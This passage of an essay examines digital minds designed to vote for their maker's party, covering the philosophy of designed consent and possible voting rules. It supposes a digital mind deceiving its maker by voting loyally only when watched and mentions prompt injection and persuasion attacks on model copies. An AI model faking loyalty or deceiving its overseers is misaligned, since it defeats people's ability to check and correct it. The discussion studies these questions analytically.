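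A maker could use this kind of concealment to get partisan voters past election officials, but the digital minds might also use it to deceive their maker. If a digital mind knew that its maker deleted disloyal copies, it would have good reason to vote loyally in every mock election and then vote as it liked in a secret ballot. Current survey results cannot rule this out. The maker's best protection would be mock elections that the mind could not tell from real ones, or tools that read its preferences directly.

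### When training teaches too much

Fine-tuning often changes more than the developer intended. After right-leaning economics training, one of the models that Graham and colleagues tested attributed most of the gap in IQ scores between Black and white Americans to genetics, a claim the original model had dismissed. A model with left-leaning training argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it. These replies came from leading questions, but milder unintended changes were common. Even training on economics answers meant to be balanced moved GPT-4.1 to the right.

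Training on non-political material can also change a model's political answers. After the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 100 conversational answers about music that favoured country over pop and hip-hop, its extremism score on questions designed to draw out hard-right views rose from 0.09 to 0.65 out of 1. Models given right-leaning economics training also became slightly more likely to say they would turn right at a fork in the road or stir clockwise. The training seems to have taught the models to imitate a kind of person, as GPT-4.1 represents that person, rather than only to adopt a set of opinions.

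A maker who only wanted votes might not care if a digital voter held repellent views on race, since it would still vote for lower taxes on data centres. But the maker could lose that vote if a new party offered both the tax cut and racist policies. Unusual combinations of views are also harder to produce. Bućan and colleagues found that models tended to fall back on familiar combinations even when instructed to adopt an unfamiliar one, such as left-wing economics with traditional social values.

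### A mind that goes on thinking

Most of these experiments tested a model within hours or days of setting its politics, and the model's weights did not change during the test. They therefore provide little evidence about a digital mind that runs for years, remembers what happens to it and wonders why it holds its views. Such a mind might discover that its maker chose its opinions to win an election, and reconsider them.

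Even slow change would add up. Suppose that 5% of the remaining loyal voters move to the rival party each year and never return. After one year, every hundred original voters add 90 votes to the maker's margin. After ten years they add only about 20, and after fourteen years most of them vote for the rival. A maker could restore the minds from an earlier saved copy, but they would lose the memories they had formed since it was saved, and a law that required continuous residence or experience might make them start the qualifying period again.

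A maker could instead design a mind to dislike questioning its loyalties. That might work, but a mind that cannot reconsider its politics may be worse at other kinds of thinking, and so less able to earn enough to cover its running costs. Nobody has tested this for as long as an electoral term.

### One argument that works on every copy

A maker can easily multiply a loyal voter by copying it exactly, but the copies will share any weakness it has. Suppose a maker has a million voters, each with a 10% chance of being won over by the rival's campaign. If they decide independently, about 100,000 will defect and the maker's net gain will be close to 800,000 votes. If they are identical and respond identically, the average net gain is the same, but there is a 10% chance that they all defect and the rival gains a million votes. In the earlier example, the maker needed just over 30 million digital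 voters to win. If they all defected, a narrow victory would become a defeat by more than 60 million votes.

Bućan and colleagues found that even models from different companies have similar weak points. When given the most authoritarian role, the seven models tended to shift most on the same questions, and the average correlation between pairs of models was 0.79. The correlations were much lower for moderate roles, between 0.34 and 0.46. The study tested how models respond to instructions, not to persuasion by an opponent, but copies of a single model would have far more in common than models from seven companies.

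An intruder might be able to change what a model says about politics without persuading anyone. In May 2025, an xAI employee acting alone added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's instructions, and Grok repeated the idea in public conversations across X until the company disabled the change. Outsiders can attempt something similar by prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that a model will read. Gudiño-Rosero tested this on models meant to summarise a group's opinions fairly, and found that reasoning made them more resistant.

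A rival that rented or stole one copy could also try thousands of arguments on it in private, resetting it after each failure, and save the best one for the eve of the election. That single message might be enough to win over the maker's other copies, whereas the Catholic Association needed a network of priests and local committees to turn Irish tenants against their landlords.

The maker could defend itself by giving each copy different memories or a slightly different personality, so that no single argument would work on all of them. But it would then have to test each variant separately, and some would probably be disloyal. It could also restore every copy from a backup the night before the election, which would undo any persuasion up to that point. The rival could still send its message on election morning.

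## Whether a designed voter's consent counts

Suppose a maker can reliably create digital minds that sincerely support its party, and it creates a million of them. Nobody threatens or pays them. They vote in secret and can give reasons for their choice. If an official tells them that their maker chose their politics, they say they are glad it did. They seem to consent to the government they elect at least as freely as most humans do.

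Someone who says that these votes aren't really the voters' own could mean that the preferences belong to the maker, that the minds have no interests a vote would protect, or that their votes can't make a government legitimate. A legitimate government has a right to rule that its opponents ought to accept.

One of these complaints can apply to a voter without the others. Before 1826, many Waterford tenants had their own political views and plenty to lose from bad laws, but their votes gave the winner little authority because the tenants feared eviction. A government can damage a ten-year-old girl's interests for decades, yet no country lets her vote. A man who supports a party only because his parents raised him to may never have examined that preference, but his vote counts as much as anyone's.

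### Does it matter where a preference came from?

People can have desires about their own desires. A smoker, for example, can crave a cigarette and wish he didn't. In the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's influential account, a desire is a person's own if she reflects on it and wants it to guide what she does, however she came to have it. The million voters pass this test because they want their party to win and are happy to be people who want that.

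But a maker can design the reflection too. If it can give a mind a wish for lower taxes on data centres, it can presumably add a wish to keep that wish. Many philosophers therefore think that a desire's history also matters. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) retells a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth works less and is thriving in her own way, until the dean of her department hypnotises her and makes her just like Ann. Both women now want to work hard, and both approve of wanting to. Yet Ann's diligence seems to be her own in a way that Beth's does not, and only their pasts explain the difference.

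A maker that retrains a mind after it has formed its own views is in the dean's position. A mind designed from scratch is a harder case, because it has no earlier values to lose. Mele imagines such a case in a universe where the laws of nature determine everything that happens. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to occur in thirty years, so she assembles a zygote (a fertilised egg) that will grow into a man named Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up, thinks things over sensibly, and does what Diana planned for reasons he accepts. He would be a designed voter if the event were an election victory.

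The zygote argument starts from the judgement that Ernie does not act freely, because of how Diana produced him. But he is not relevantly different from other people in his universe, whose actions also follow from causes that existed before they were born. So they don't act freely either.

Derk Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion through four versions of a murder by Professor Plum. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's brain from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his home and community trained him to be ruthless, and in the fourth, he is the product of ordinary cause and effect. Plum approves of his own motives in every version. Pereboom sees no difference between the versions that would make Plum responsible in one but not another, so he concludes that if Plum isn't responsible when scientists control him, he isn't responsible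 in any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* credits Pereboom with showing the force of this kind of argument.

Anyone who finds the conclusion absurd can reverse the argument. Ordinary people act freely enough, Ernie is no different, and so Ernie acts freely too. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, John Martin Fischer argues that even if two parents conceived a child with a precise plan for what he would do thirty years later, their intentions would not affect whether he was responsible for doing it. Mickelson offers a different explanation, that Ernie lacks free will because he did not create the self he started with, which is also true of everyone else.

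These views don't justify counting human votes while rejecting designed ones, because they imply that either both kinds of voter are free or neither is. A theory like Mele's, on which mid-life tampering matters, would rule out the retrained mind, but it gives no reason to object to a maker who alters nobody. Suppose a party finds a lifelong supporter, scans her brain with her permission and runs a million copies. Each copy remembers the meetings she went to and the year she nearly changed sides. If her politics are her own, so are theirs. The party has still gained a million votes by making voters, so fake preferences can't be the only thing wrong with the practice.

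### Designing children and designing voters

Philosophers had a similar argument about human children when genetic engineering began to look possible. Jürgen Habermas, in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), pointed out that a child can resist her upbringing but not a decision about her genes. He feared that a child whose parents had selected her traits might not see herself as the author of her own life, or as the equal of the people who designed her. Michael Sandel, in *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), worried more about the parents. He thought that trying to control a child's nature would damage their ability to accept the child as a gift.

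Sandel's objection that design damages parental love has little force here, because a campaign that orders a million voters does not love them as a parent would. Habermas's point about equality is more relevant. Citizens are supposed to take part in an election as equals, and it is hard to see two citizens as equals if one of them wrote the other's opinions.

The usual reply is that nobody chooses their starting values. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) argues that engineers could give a machine any personality without compromising its autonomy, provided it acted on coherent reasons, because "nature and society do the same to us". In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen imagines that after many millions of years of natural selection, humans are born with a much stronger love of art or science. They would surely be as free as people are now, and if a machine built a perfect duplicate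 of one of them, it would be odd to call the duplicate less free.

A voter whose preferences were designed seems no less free than a person whose taste for sugar came from evolution. But when one citizen designs another's preferences and profits from them, the other voters have a complaint even if the designed voter has none. Evolution gives them no such complaint because it doesn't compete for political power.

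Shulman and Bostrom take the comparison with children seriously and accept that there may be something wrong with controlling a mind's inclinations by a method that bypasses its will. But they suggest that digital minds differ from children in two ways. First, parents can leave their child's genes to chance, while a programmer may have no such default and have to pick some objective, in which case it may be reasonable to pick the one with better consequences. Second, an engineered human's implanted desires might clash with her deeper ones. She might feel terribly guilty about disappointing her parents, for instance, and sacrifice too much to please them. A digital mind might avoid this conflict if it were more unified, or if its maker added the new preference with a "light touch" that left the rest of its life alone.

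The lack of default political opinions in a designed mind is a weaker excuse for choosing its party than it seems. A programmer has to choose some training text but can do so without choosing a party. The maker could assign each mind's politics at random, or match the spread of opinion among existing voters, which would keep the leading party ahead. Electoral districts have no natural boundaries either, so somebody has to draw them. People generally conclude that this should be someone other than the governing party, which could draw them to suit itself. A whole brain emulation, moreover, does have a default, which is the opinions of the person whose brain it copies.

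A digital mind would have a more pleasant life without inner conflict, but such conflict is also how people escape loyalties that others gave them. The Waterford tenants rebelled because they cared about something besides their landlords' goodwill. A mind with no contrary desires would have no such motive to rebel. How little a design intrudes on a mind's life would not show whether the design is good, because a mind could spend its days on music and chess, feel no strain, and still vote for its maker's party every four years.

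### Servants who love their work

A related dispute is whether it would be wrong to create AI servants who enjoy serving. Petersen imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that builds a person to any specification. One button makes a person who loves doing laundry about as much as humans love food or sex. Petersen argues that pressing it might be permissible. The launderer would be useful to other people but would also be pursuing its own ends, so nobody would be treating it merely as a tool. It could reflect on its love of laundry, and if it reasoned its way out of that love, forcing it to continue would be wrong. People would also owe it laundry to do, even if they stopped wearing clothes.

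Petersen also asks who the victim would be. The launderer can't complain that it should have been a sculptor, because pressing the sculptor button would have created someone else. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Petersen still feels that something is "ethically fishy", but he distrusts that feeling because gut reactions to unfamiliar kinds of people have a poor record.

Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2018), are less comfortable with AIs designed to serve cheerfully. In one of their examples, the makers of Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument, give it an overwhelming desire to dive into the Sun and send back data. It dies in ecstasy, believing it chose the mission freely. If the mission were trivial, they argue, Sun Probe would lack self-respect, and creating it would be wrong. They want any AI that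 deserves as much moral consideration as a human to have self-respect and the freedom to explore values its makers did not choose.

Schwitzgebel's *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (2025) compares a class of delighted AI servants to a race of slaves. His manuscript *Humanlike* (2026) says that AI with humanlike moral standing should have both the ability and the inclination to rebel if people mistreat it. These would be good qualities in a voter too, because an election restrains a government only if some of its supporters would stop supporting it if it governed badly.

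Bales considers willing servants that are about as intelligent as humans, happy, and free to leave, but have no desires unconnected with serving. He thinks this damages their autonomy in two ways. First, their desires all derive from other people's, since a servant vacuums only because somebody else wants a clean floor. Bales compares the servants to the philosopher Thomas Hill's deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Second, the servants have these desires only to suit their creator.

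A designed voter's desires need not be derivative, since it might want lower taxes on data centres for their own sake and not care what its maker wants. Bales also allows that people could create minds to serve them to some extent without impairing the minds' autonomy, as long as the minds had enough other desires, including some they could give up. Labradors, for example, were bred to love fetching but have plenty of desires that no human planned. But his objection about origins still applies to the voter's politics, because it was given them to suit its maker, so it might be autonomous in general but not in how it votes.

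Bales also answers the non-identity problem by arguing that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. A man who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is out of the room may wrong her without harming her. Similarly, a couple who had a child in order to sell it into slavery would act wrongly even if the child preferred that life to never existing.

Not everyone will find this convincing. *Digital Minds*, by Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, lists willing servitude as an open problem because it is hard to explain why creating beings who are authentically happy to serve would be wrong. That question matters much less for designed voters, because the launderer affects only the owners of the clothes, while a voter helps to decide what its neighbours pay in tax and whether they go to war. Those neighbours existed before the voter did, so its maker cannot use the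 non-identity problem to answer their complaints. Petersen's argument could therefore be correct about laundry without justifying the creation of even one partisan voter.

The law might also treat the two cases differently. Chomanski argues that even if creating AI servants is immoral, criminal law should not prevent it, except perhaps when the servants are extremely servile. A country could follow that advice and still refuse to let minds designed to be loyal decide an election.

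### Emma, who may not have opinions

Refusing would have a downside if the minds have interests that need protection. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) explores this through the story of Emma, a whole brain emulation that a company called OpenMind creates in 2080. Emma begins as a rough average of thousands of scanned brains. To make her safe and useful, OpenMind secretly tests her, tricks her into thinking she has escaped, erases her memory, and adjusts her mind whenever she makes an undesirable choice. Some adjustments link unwanted thoughts to fear until she stops having them. This stage lasts about ten million subjective years, or just under two calendar years. By the end, she holds her values deeply and they feel authentic to her, but OpenMind has also given her a strong aversion to reflecting on them.

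Emma would pass Frankfurt's test if she were willing to take it. Bradley and Saad call what happened to her brainwashing, one of ten wrongs they think OpenMind has probably done her. Another is excluding her from politics. Laws and economic arrangements shape her whole existence, and she has the abilities of a normal adult, so she has a similar interest in having a say. OpenMind does not even let her form political opinions, because an apolitical product is less likely to annoy customers.

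Their argument does not require certainty that Emma is conscious. They think OpenMind would have to justify how it treats her even if there were only a 1% chance that she has interests comparable to a human's.

OpenMind and a maker of voters do opposite things to a mind's politics, but both take away its chance to form its own views. Suppose OpenMind instead gave every Emma a passion for one party and the right to vote. Her vote would do little for her, because if a government doubled the price of the computing that keeps her alive and she still supported it, it would have no electoral reason to reconsider, and the opposition would have no reason to court her.

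A designed voter's consent would not be enough to protect her. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard for AI systems, even those as capable as a human adult, because a maker might engineer it. Since employers like compliance, one unusually compliant individual might also copy itself until its copies formed an enormous exploited underclass. Bostrom and Shulman therefore advise against creating minds that would probably be unhappy, even if those minds would approve of having been made.

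Even if a guardian would be better than a vote that does nothing for the voter, Bradley and Saad doubt that an AI welfare officer inside OpenMind would be enough, because Emma's life also depends on institutions the company doesn't control, and customers may run her in countries where nobody represents her.

It would also be unfair to conclude that designed minds have forfeited their claim to a vote. If a nephew bullies an elderly woman into changing her will, a court may set the will aside, but it doesn't rule that she can never make another, because the fault is his. A mind like Emma has a real claim to political protection, and her maker has also seriously wronged her by making the normal form of protection useless to her. That wrong is a poor reason to ignore her claim.

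### When the winner made the voters

Bradley and Saad consider whether Emma's consent could make OpenMind's treatment of her acceptable, and they find several obstacles. She would have to consent to the process before it began, even though the process itself shapes her consent. Her consent would need to be informed, but the process depends on deceiving her. The treatment harms her mainly for other people's benefit, so it calls for stronger evidence of consent, just as doctors demand stronger evidence from someone giving a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having routine treatment. Her mind also changes so much during the process that consent at one stage is little evidence of consent at the next.

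As a partial remedy for changes to an existing mind, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that its owner save a copy beforehand. The copy would then review the effects of the change and approve or veto them. The younger Beth could have told the dean to undo the change to her. This remedy doesn't work for a mind designed from scratch, because it has no earlier version to consult.

Consent also matters because a democratic government claims the right to rule partly on the grounds that the people it governs chose it and could have refused. Suppose a maker wins office through voters it designed to support it. It can cite their votes as its right to govern, but they voted that way because of its design. The election therefore only repeats the maker's own decision, and adds nothing to whatever right it had before. After East German workers rebelled in 1953, the playwright Bertolt Brecht suggested in a poem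 that the government might find it simpler to dissolve the people and elect another, and a maker of digital voters could do something very close to that.

One objection is that every government shapes its voters. States write school curriculums, fund broadcasters and teach children to respect the constitution, and nobody thinks this makes every election void. Designing voters differs from this partly in degree, but a useful test is whether the voters would have removed the government if it had governed badly enough. Human electorates have often done so despite their schooling. A bloc of voters reliably designed to be loyal never would, so its support is not evidence of how well the government performed. The test doesn't depend on a theory of free will or treat a voter's body or birth as a defect.

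Some humans would also fail a test of mental independence. Many people would vote for their party whatever it did. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines people letting a very capable AI decide whom they vote for, to save effort, and holds that citizens without autonomy cannot vote freely. Even if that is true, letting officials decide which citizens are autonomous enough would be dangerous. Southern US states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, and a test of mental independence would be even easier to abuse. It is safer to ask whether one party has created a large bloc of voters who can't desert it than to examine voters one by one.

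Legitimacy doesn't depend only on consent. Many democrats think a government is legitimate if everyone it rules has an equal say, however they use it. On that view, a country that denied 30 million designed persons the vote would be partly illegitimate, even if excluding them kept its elections honest, because millions would live under laws they had no part in making. But if the country counted their votes, their maker would choose the government. Once a maker has created enough minds, the country may have no way to form a fully legitimate government.

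### How little 1,001 copies know

Copies also reduce the benefit of pooling many people's judgement. Suppose 1,001 people vote independently on a question that has a right answer, and each has a 51% chance of getting it right. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority will be right about 74% of the time, because the mistakes partly cancel out. If the voters are exact copies who respond identically, the majority is right only 51% of the time.

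Relatively few copies can spoil the collective judgement of independent voters. In the table below, the newcomers are all copies of one additional voter, who is also right 51% of the time.

| Copies added to 1,001 independent voters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 10 | 73% |
| 30 | 67% |
| 100 | 51% |

Among the 1,001 independent voters, the right answer leads by 20 votes on average, and the lead typically varies by about 32 either way. A bloc of 100 voters, only 9% of the electorate, can therefore nearly always decide the result.

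Unlike the copies in the table, which consider the question once, a voter designed to support one side regardless of the evidence never considers it. If a maker added 100 such voters to the 1,001, the maker's side would win more than 99% of the time, even when it was wrong.

The theorem may not apply to many political disputes, because they are about what people value and may have no right answer. Humans don't judge independently either, since they share newspapers, churches and families. The theorem can also favour a digital mind. A thousand copies of a mind that is right 95% of the time would do much better than 1,001 independent humans who are each right 51% of the time. But that is a reason to ask the mind for advice, which requires only one copy. And about 6,800 such humans voting independently would be right as often as the mind, and even a small country has more voters than that.

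### A majority designed to protect humans

Shulman and Bostrom propose a supermajority of happy digital minds, designed to keep protecting the humans and animals they heavily outnumber. This proposal, which many humans might like, is the hardest test for these arguments.

Shulman and Bostrom think such an arrangement could be very good for almost everyone. If digital minds received 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%, total welfare would be nearly as high as if digital minds had everything. Yet humans might find the outcome at least 90% as desirable as keeping everything themselves, because a digital economy would be so much larger than today's. They compare this to how societies support elderly and disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family, all of which have expensive needs. They suggest it would also help if the digital minds endorsed the arrangement.

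But that endorsement would come from the design. Humans would be creating a loyal majority to defend their own position, possibly forever. Anyone who accepts this but condemns a party for manufacturing voters needs a principle that distinguishes the two cases.

Good consequences don't distinguish giving minds desires that protect humans from designing them to vote for a party, because every party believes its victory would be good for the country. The minds' happiness and approval don't distinguish the two projects either, since a party could design its voters to be just as happy and approving. Bales's objection about origins seems to forbid both, because humans would give the minds protective desires that suited humans. A strict rule against designing any political preference would also forbid both, and might leave humans at the mercy of whatever values the minds happened to acquire.

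A better principle would be to judge designers by what they settle in advance. Most people are content for schools to teach children that murder and slavery are wrong, but would be angry if a school taught them which party to support. Rules against murder and slavery protect everyone, including people who lose elections, and leave almost every other political question open. A maker could similarly design minds that refused to kill, enslave or starve anyone, human or digital, and let them form their own views about the rest. All parties could agree to this without knowing who would later be in the majority, though none could agree to let its rival manufacture voters.

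This principle would permit a modest version of the protective supermajority, but Shulman and Bostrom speak of preserving human property rights and social privilege as well as protecting humans from violence. They later suggest that existing humanity should control a significant share of all accessible wealth, perhaps 10%. Their own test is whether people would accept the same treatment of humans. If an aristocracy edited the genes of commoners' children so that they grew up wanting to defend its estates, few people would find that acceptable, however contented the children were.

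Shulman and Bostrom could answer that the aristocrats would survive losing their estates, while humans who lost all their property to faster and cleverer minds might not survive. That is a good reason to guarantee humans their lives and a comfortable living, but a much weaker reason to guarantee a small minority a tenth of everything.

The supermajority would also need some freedom to change its mind, if Schwitzgebel and Garza are right about what makers owe the minds they create. That freedom would make the minds less dependable guardians, but without it they would be stuck with desires they could not give up, which Mele counts as compulsion. Even if humans may design the minds to protect them, the minds' votes would not prove that humans deserve protection. Humans would have to defend this protection with reasons that a mind with different values could accept.

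The modest design would disappoint humans who wanted complete security. A majority built this way would never vote to starve humans, but after a fair debate it might decide that 10% of the world's wealth was too much for them and cut their share to 1%. The principle that forbids manufacturing partisans would require humans to accept losing that vote.

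## Voting rules that would remove the incentive

A country could remove the incentive to manufacture voters without determining how any mind came by its opinions. It would need a rule under which creating a mind added no vote, or added one too slowly or expensively to be worthwhile.

We can test every proposal on the same example. Ada, a human citizen, has her brain scanned and runs 999 emulated copies of herself. The copies all support her party, and each costs $1,000 a year, as assumed earlier.

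| Rule | Votes held by Ada and her 999 copies |
|---|---|
| One vote for every instance | 1,000 |
| One vote shared by a person and all copies | 1 |
| Votes weighted by how much voters differ | 1 if the copies are exact, up to 1,000 if she disguises them |
| 15% of a vote for each copy | About 151 |
| One vote for every instance after ten years | 1 for ten years, then 1,000 |
| No votes for digital minds | 1 |

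A low number is not enough to recommend a rule, since Ada's copies may be people with interests of their own.

### One vote for Ada and all her copies

Under the shared-vote rule, a person and all their copies have one vote between them. Shulman and Bostrom mention the idea in a sentence, and Dearnaley develops it under the heading "One Upload, One Vote" in *3. Uploading*, a post on LessWrong. Dearnaley thinks uploads, or emulated people, need rights because they would have ordinary human desires and would hate being second-class citizens. When allocating votes, Dearnaley thinks the law should count the biological person each upload came from. An upload would inherit that person's vote if scanning destroyed their brain, or share it with them and any other copies if they survived.

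A reader objected that no democracy lets everyone vote, and that many past societies kept most of their people powerless. Dearnaley replied that an advanced society can't safely leave even a few skilled people with a serious grievance, because they could do great damage. The reader wondered whether this applied to uploads, since people could power down the troublemakers or copy them less often.

There is also a principled case for related instances of a program sharing a vote. The law holds a woman of sixty responsible for what she did at thirty, although she may have changed a great deal. Bostrom and Shulman point out that two instances of a program can be more closely related than a person's younger and older selves, and suggest that related instances might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively. Their examples are intellectual property and reputation, but the argument would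 also apply to voting.

Dearnaley would make the copies share one unit of moral worth and one set of human rights as well as one vote. That goes too far, because if Ada's copies can suffer, killing one of them is not a thousandth of a murder. Sharing a vote is much easier to defend because a vote, unlike protection from murder, gives its holder power over other people.

Ada and her copies could split a single vote into fractions or cast it as a bloc. Suppose Ada and 599 copies still support her party, while the other 400 have come to prefer the rival. With fractions, the party gains 0.6 of a vote and the rival 0.4. With a bloc vote, the party gets the whole vote. Fractions seem fairer, and they would stop Ada from keeping the vote to herself.

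The rule works well when a mind splits into a thousand for polling day and merges again afterwards, because the total number of votes never changes. Mergers between different people are harder to handle. If uploads of ten people merge into a single mind that keeps all ten votes, a party could merge its supporters into one voter who reliably backs it. If the merged mind keeps only one vote, the ten lose nine votes between them, but nobody has a reason to merge for political gain.

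### Copies that grow apart

The rule is hardest on copies that live long enough to become different people. After twenty years, one of Ada's copies might be a judge who opposes her party, and another might care only about fishing rights. Each would still have a thousandth of a vote, while the humans they work with would each have a whole one.

Giving each copy a full vote after eighteen years would be fairer to the judge, but Ada would then have manufactured up to 999 votes. If running costs fell fivefold a year, the wait would cost her only about $1,250 per copy. The rule would most benefit makers who designed their copies not to change, because copies who had become different people would be less useful to them.

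As a compromise, a legislature could let the family's total vote grow no faster than a large human family. If it doubled every 28 years, about one human generation, Ada and her copies would hold two votes after 28 years and 1,000 after about 280, which would give other parties plenty of time to respond. But the judge would have only a five-hundredth of a vote after 28 years, and there is no obvious way to give her more without also rewarding Ada.

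Human votes end at death, but an upload might vote forever. Suppose everyone uploads at death, births stay constant, and each person votes for sixty years as a biological human. After sixty years there would be as many uploaded voters as biological ones, and after 120 years twice as many, even if nobody ever made a second copy. A party could also gain an advantage without creating new voters, by paying to upload its own dying supporters but not its opponent's. A country could prevent this by ending an upload's vote after a fixed number of years, but healthy voters would then lose their vote solely because of their age.

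### Minds with no original

A mind designed from scratch has no biological person whose vote it can share. One solution is to make it share its maker's vote. If Ada designed 999 new minds, she and they would share one vote. She couldn't get round the rule by paying friends to register as the makers, since each friend would also have only one vote to divide. Companies have no votes, so minds made by a company would have none either.

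This rule keeps the number of votes equal to the number of people who were once biological humans. It removes the incentive completely, but it makes a designed mind's voting power depend on who made it. A mind that a widower designed as a friend would have half a vote, while an identical mind designed by a company would have none.

A more generous rule would give a designed mind its own vote if making it had been at least as slow, expensive and politically unpredictable as raising a child. The maker would then have no advantage over a parent. But officials would have to check that the maker couldn't predict the mind's politics, perhaps by having someone else choose its early education at random, and the maker would have a strong incentive to cheat.

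### Measuring how much voters differ

A similarity rule would let officials ignore where minds came from. They would give each pair of voters a similarity score from 0, for voters with nothing in common, to 1, for exact copies. A voter's weight would be 1 divided by the sum of that voter's scores with everyone, including a score of 1 with themselves. A person unlike anyone else would have one vote. Ada and 999 exact copies would each have a thousandth of a vote.

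The weights rise quickly as the copies become less alike. The table assumes that every pair in Ada's group has the same score and that no one in the group resembles anyone outside it.

| Similarity between any two of them | Total votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 91 |
| 0 | 1,000 |

Ada would therefore give each copy a different accent, favourite colour and set of childhood memories, but leave its party loyalty unchanged. A simple program could try millions of trivial changes and keep the ones that lowered the score most.

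If officials responded by comparing only the voters' politics, humans who had never met would lose part of their votes for agreeing with each other, and the most popular party would lose the most. If they instead compared everything except politics, identical twins might lose part of their votes while Ada's disguised copies kept theirs.

The rule would also require officials to examine people's minds. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that making prospective citizens take a test of their mental abilities would be insulting, even if almost everybody passed. They are discussing tests of whether an AI system can feel, but a similarity test would intrude further because it would also need to examine memories and opinions.

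### Fifteen per cent of a vote

Another proposal starts from doubt about whether digital minds are persons. Schwitzgebel, in *Debatable AI Persons*, considers a system called Billy that has a 15% chance of deserving the full rights of a person. Under "credence-weighted" rights, Billy would get 15% of whatever can be divided, and 15% of a vote.

If Ada's 999 copies had the same status as Billy, they would have 999 × 0.15 votes, or just under 150, and Ada's own vote would bring the total to about 151. Each additional vote would cost her $6,667 a year instead of $1,000, and the majority that cost $30 billion in the earlier estimate would cost $200 billion. But if prices fell 13-fold a year, a vote would cost $1,000 again after about nine months. A maker could also try to raise the 15% by designing minds that seemed more human or by funding research that found them conscious.

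The weight is also certain to be wrong, because with exact copies, either all of them are persons or none are. If they are persons, each loses 85% of a vote it deserves, and if they are not, Ada has gained 150 votes from machines. Schwitzgebel recognises that the AI systems might be badly oppressed and that large numbers of them could still sway elections. He also doubts that anyone could justify a precise percentage.

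Schwitzgebel finds "patchy rights" more workable. A system that might be a person would have full rights in some areas and none in others. It might be free to speak and travel and be legally protected from assault and murder, but have no right to reproduce or vote. Ada would then have one vote. Schwitzgebel admits that this would make any systems that really are persons second-class citizens. He would prefer that nobody make such systems unless truly necessary.

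### Permits, quotas and bonds

A country could limit how many minds anyone makes instead of changing its voting rules. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a prospective parent who could reproduce very quickly might have to post a bond large enough to meet the children's needs, or get one of a limited number of permits. Bostrom and Shulman think the creation of digital minds needs regulation in any case, because a profit-seeking company or a state may not care about its creations as parents usually do.

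A bond would protect minds better than it would protect elections. If investments return 4% a year after inflation, a $25,000 bond would cover one mind's running costs of $1,000 a year forever. Ada would need about $25 million for her 999 copies, and a maker would need $750 billion for 30 million voters. But the required bond falls with the cost of running a mind. If that cost fell 13-fold, the bond for 30 million voters would be only $58 billion. A legislature could set the bond much higher, but then only the rich could create voters.

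A quota directly limits the number of new digital minds. Suppose a country with 150 million voters issues permits for 1.5 million new digital minds a year. A maker who obtained every permit would need twenty years to create 30 million voters. But 230,000 voters could have reversed the American presidential election of 2024, and one year's permits would allow more than six times that many.

The effect would depend on who received the permits. If they were auctioned, a party seeking votes might outbid a hospital that needed nurses. If the government handed them out, it could favour its friends, as Durham's corporation did when it granted freedoms. A lottery would be harder to rig, as long as winners could not sell their permits and nobody could enter thousands of times under false names.

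Quotas also prevent copying that has nothing to do with elections. If Ada were a surgeon, a country facing an epidemic might want 999 more of her. A quota might allow only three, while the shared-vote rule would let her make them all without gaining any extra political power.

Enforcing either limit would require knowing what was running on privately owned computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that could see everything on a machine, report only whether it had found a crime, and discard its memories of the inspection. The inspector's program could be public so that anyone could check how it worked. They also warn that ordinary punishment may not deter groups of minds whose members would sacrifice themselves for a cause. In that case, the state might have to punish their makers instead.

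Qualifying periods need less surveillance. The Durham Act's twelve-month wait gave opponents some warning, and a similar wait for digital voters would do the same. But it would only delay a maker who can plan ahead. A permanently frozen roll would hold Ada to one vote, but it would also exclude every later copy for life.

### Fixed shares: the example of Lebanon

A country could also fix the shares of political power that humans and digital minds hold, regardless of how many there are of each. Lebanon has long divided the seats in its parliament among religious communities in this way.

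The French authorities who ruled Lebanon held a census in 1932. It found that Christians made up slightly more than half of the residents, and a larger majority if the count included emigrants. When Lebanon became independent in 1943, its leaders agreed that the president would be a Maronite Christian and the prime minister a Sunni Muslim, and that Christians would hold six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims, a group that included the Druze. By custom, the speaker of parliament came to be a Shia Muslim.

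The Muslim population grew faster, but under the ratio no community could win more seats by having more children or bringing in immigrants. The government has never held another census, partly because the results might have upset the arrangement. Muslims increasingly objected that they had too few seats for their share of the population. That grievance, disputes over Palestinian armed groups, and the involvement of foreign powers all contributed to the civil war of 1975 to 1990, in which perhaps 150,000 people died. In 1989, members of parliament meeting in Taif, Saudi Arabia, agreed to divide the seats equally.

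Lebanon's parliament now has 64 Christians and 64 Muslims, although Christians are probably only about a third of the population. If they are also a third of the voters, they have twice as many seats per voter as Muslims. The arrangement reassures Christians that they will keep half the seats even though they are outnumbered, and neither side can govern without some members of the other. But it has helped sectarian leaders to keep power, and rival blocs have repeatedly obstructed each other. The country had no president from May 2014 to October 2016, or from October 2022 to January 2025.

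Fixed shares did not end Lebanese worries about the size of each sect. Lebanon has refused citizenship to most Palestinian refugees, who are mainly Sunni, and has long barred Lebanese women married to foreigners from passing their nationality to their children. Politicians have defended both policies as ways to preserve the sectarian balance. Their concern is understandable, because the 1989 change showed that a growing population could eventually win a larger share. A fixed share therefore discourages makers from manufacturing voters only if they expect it to last.

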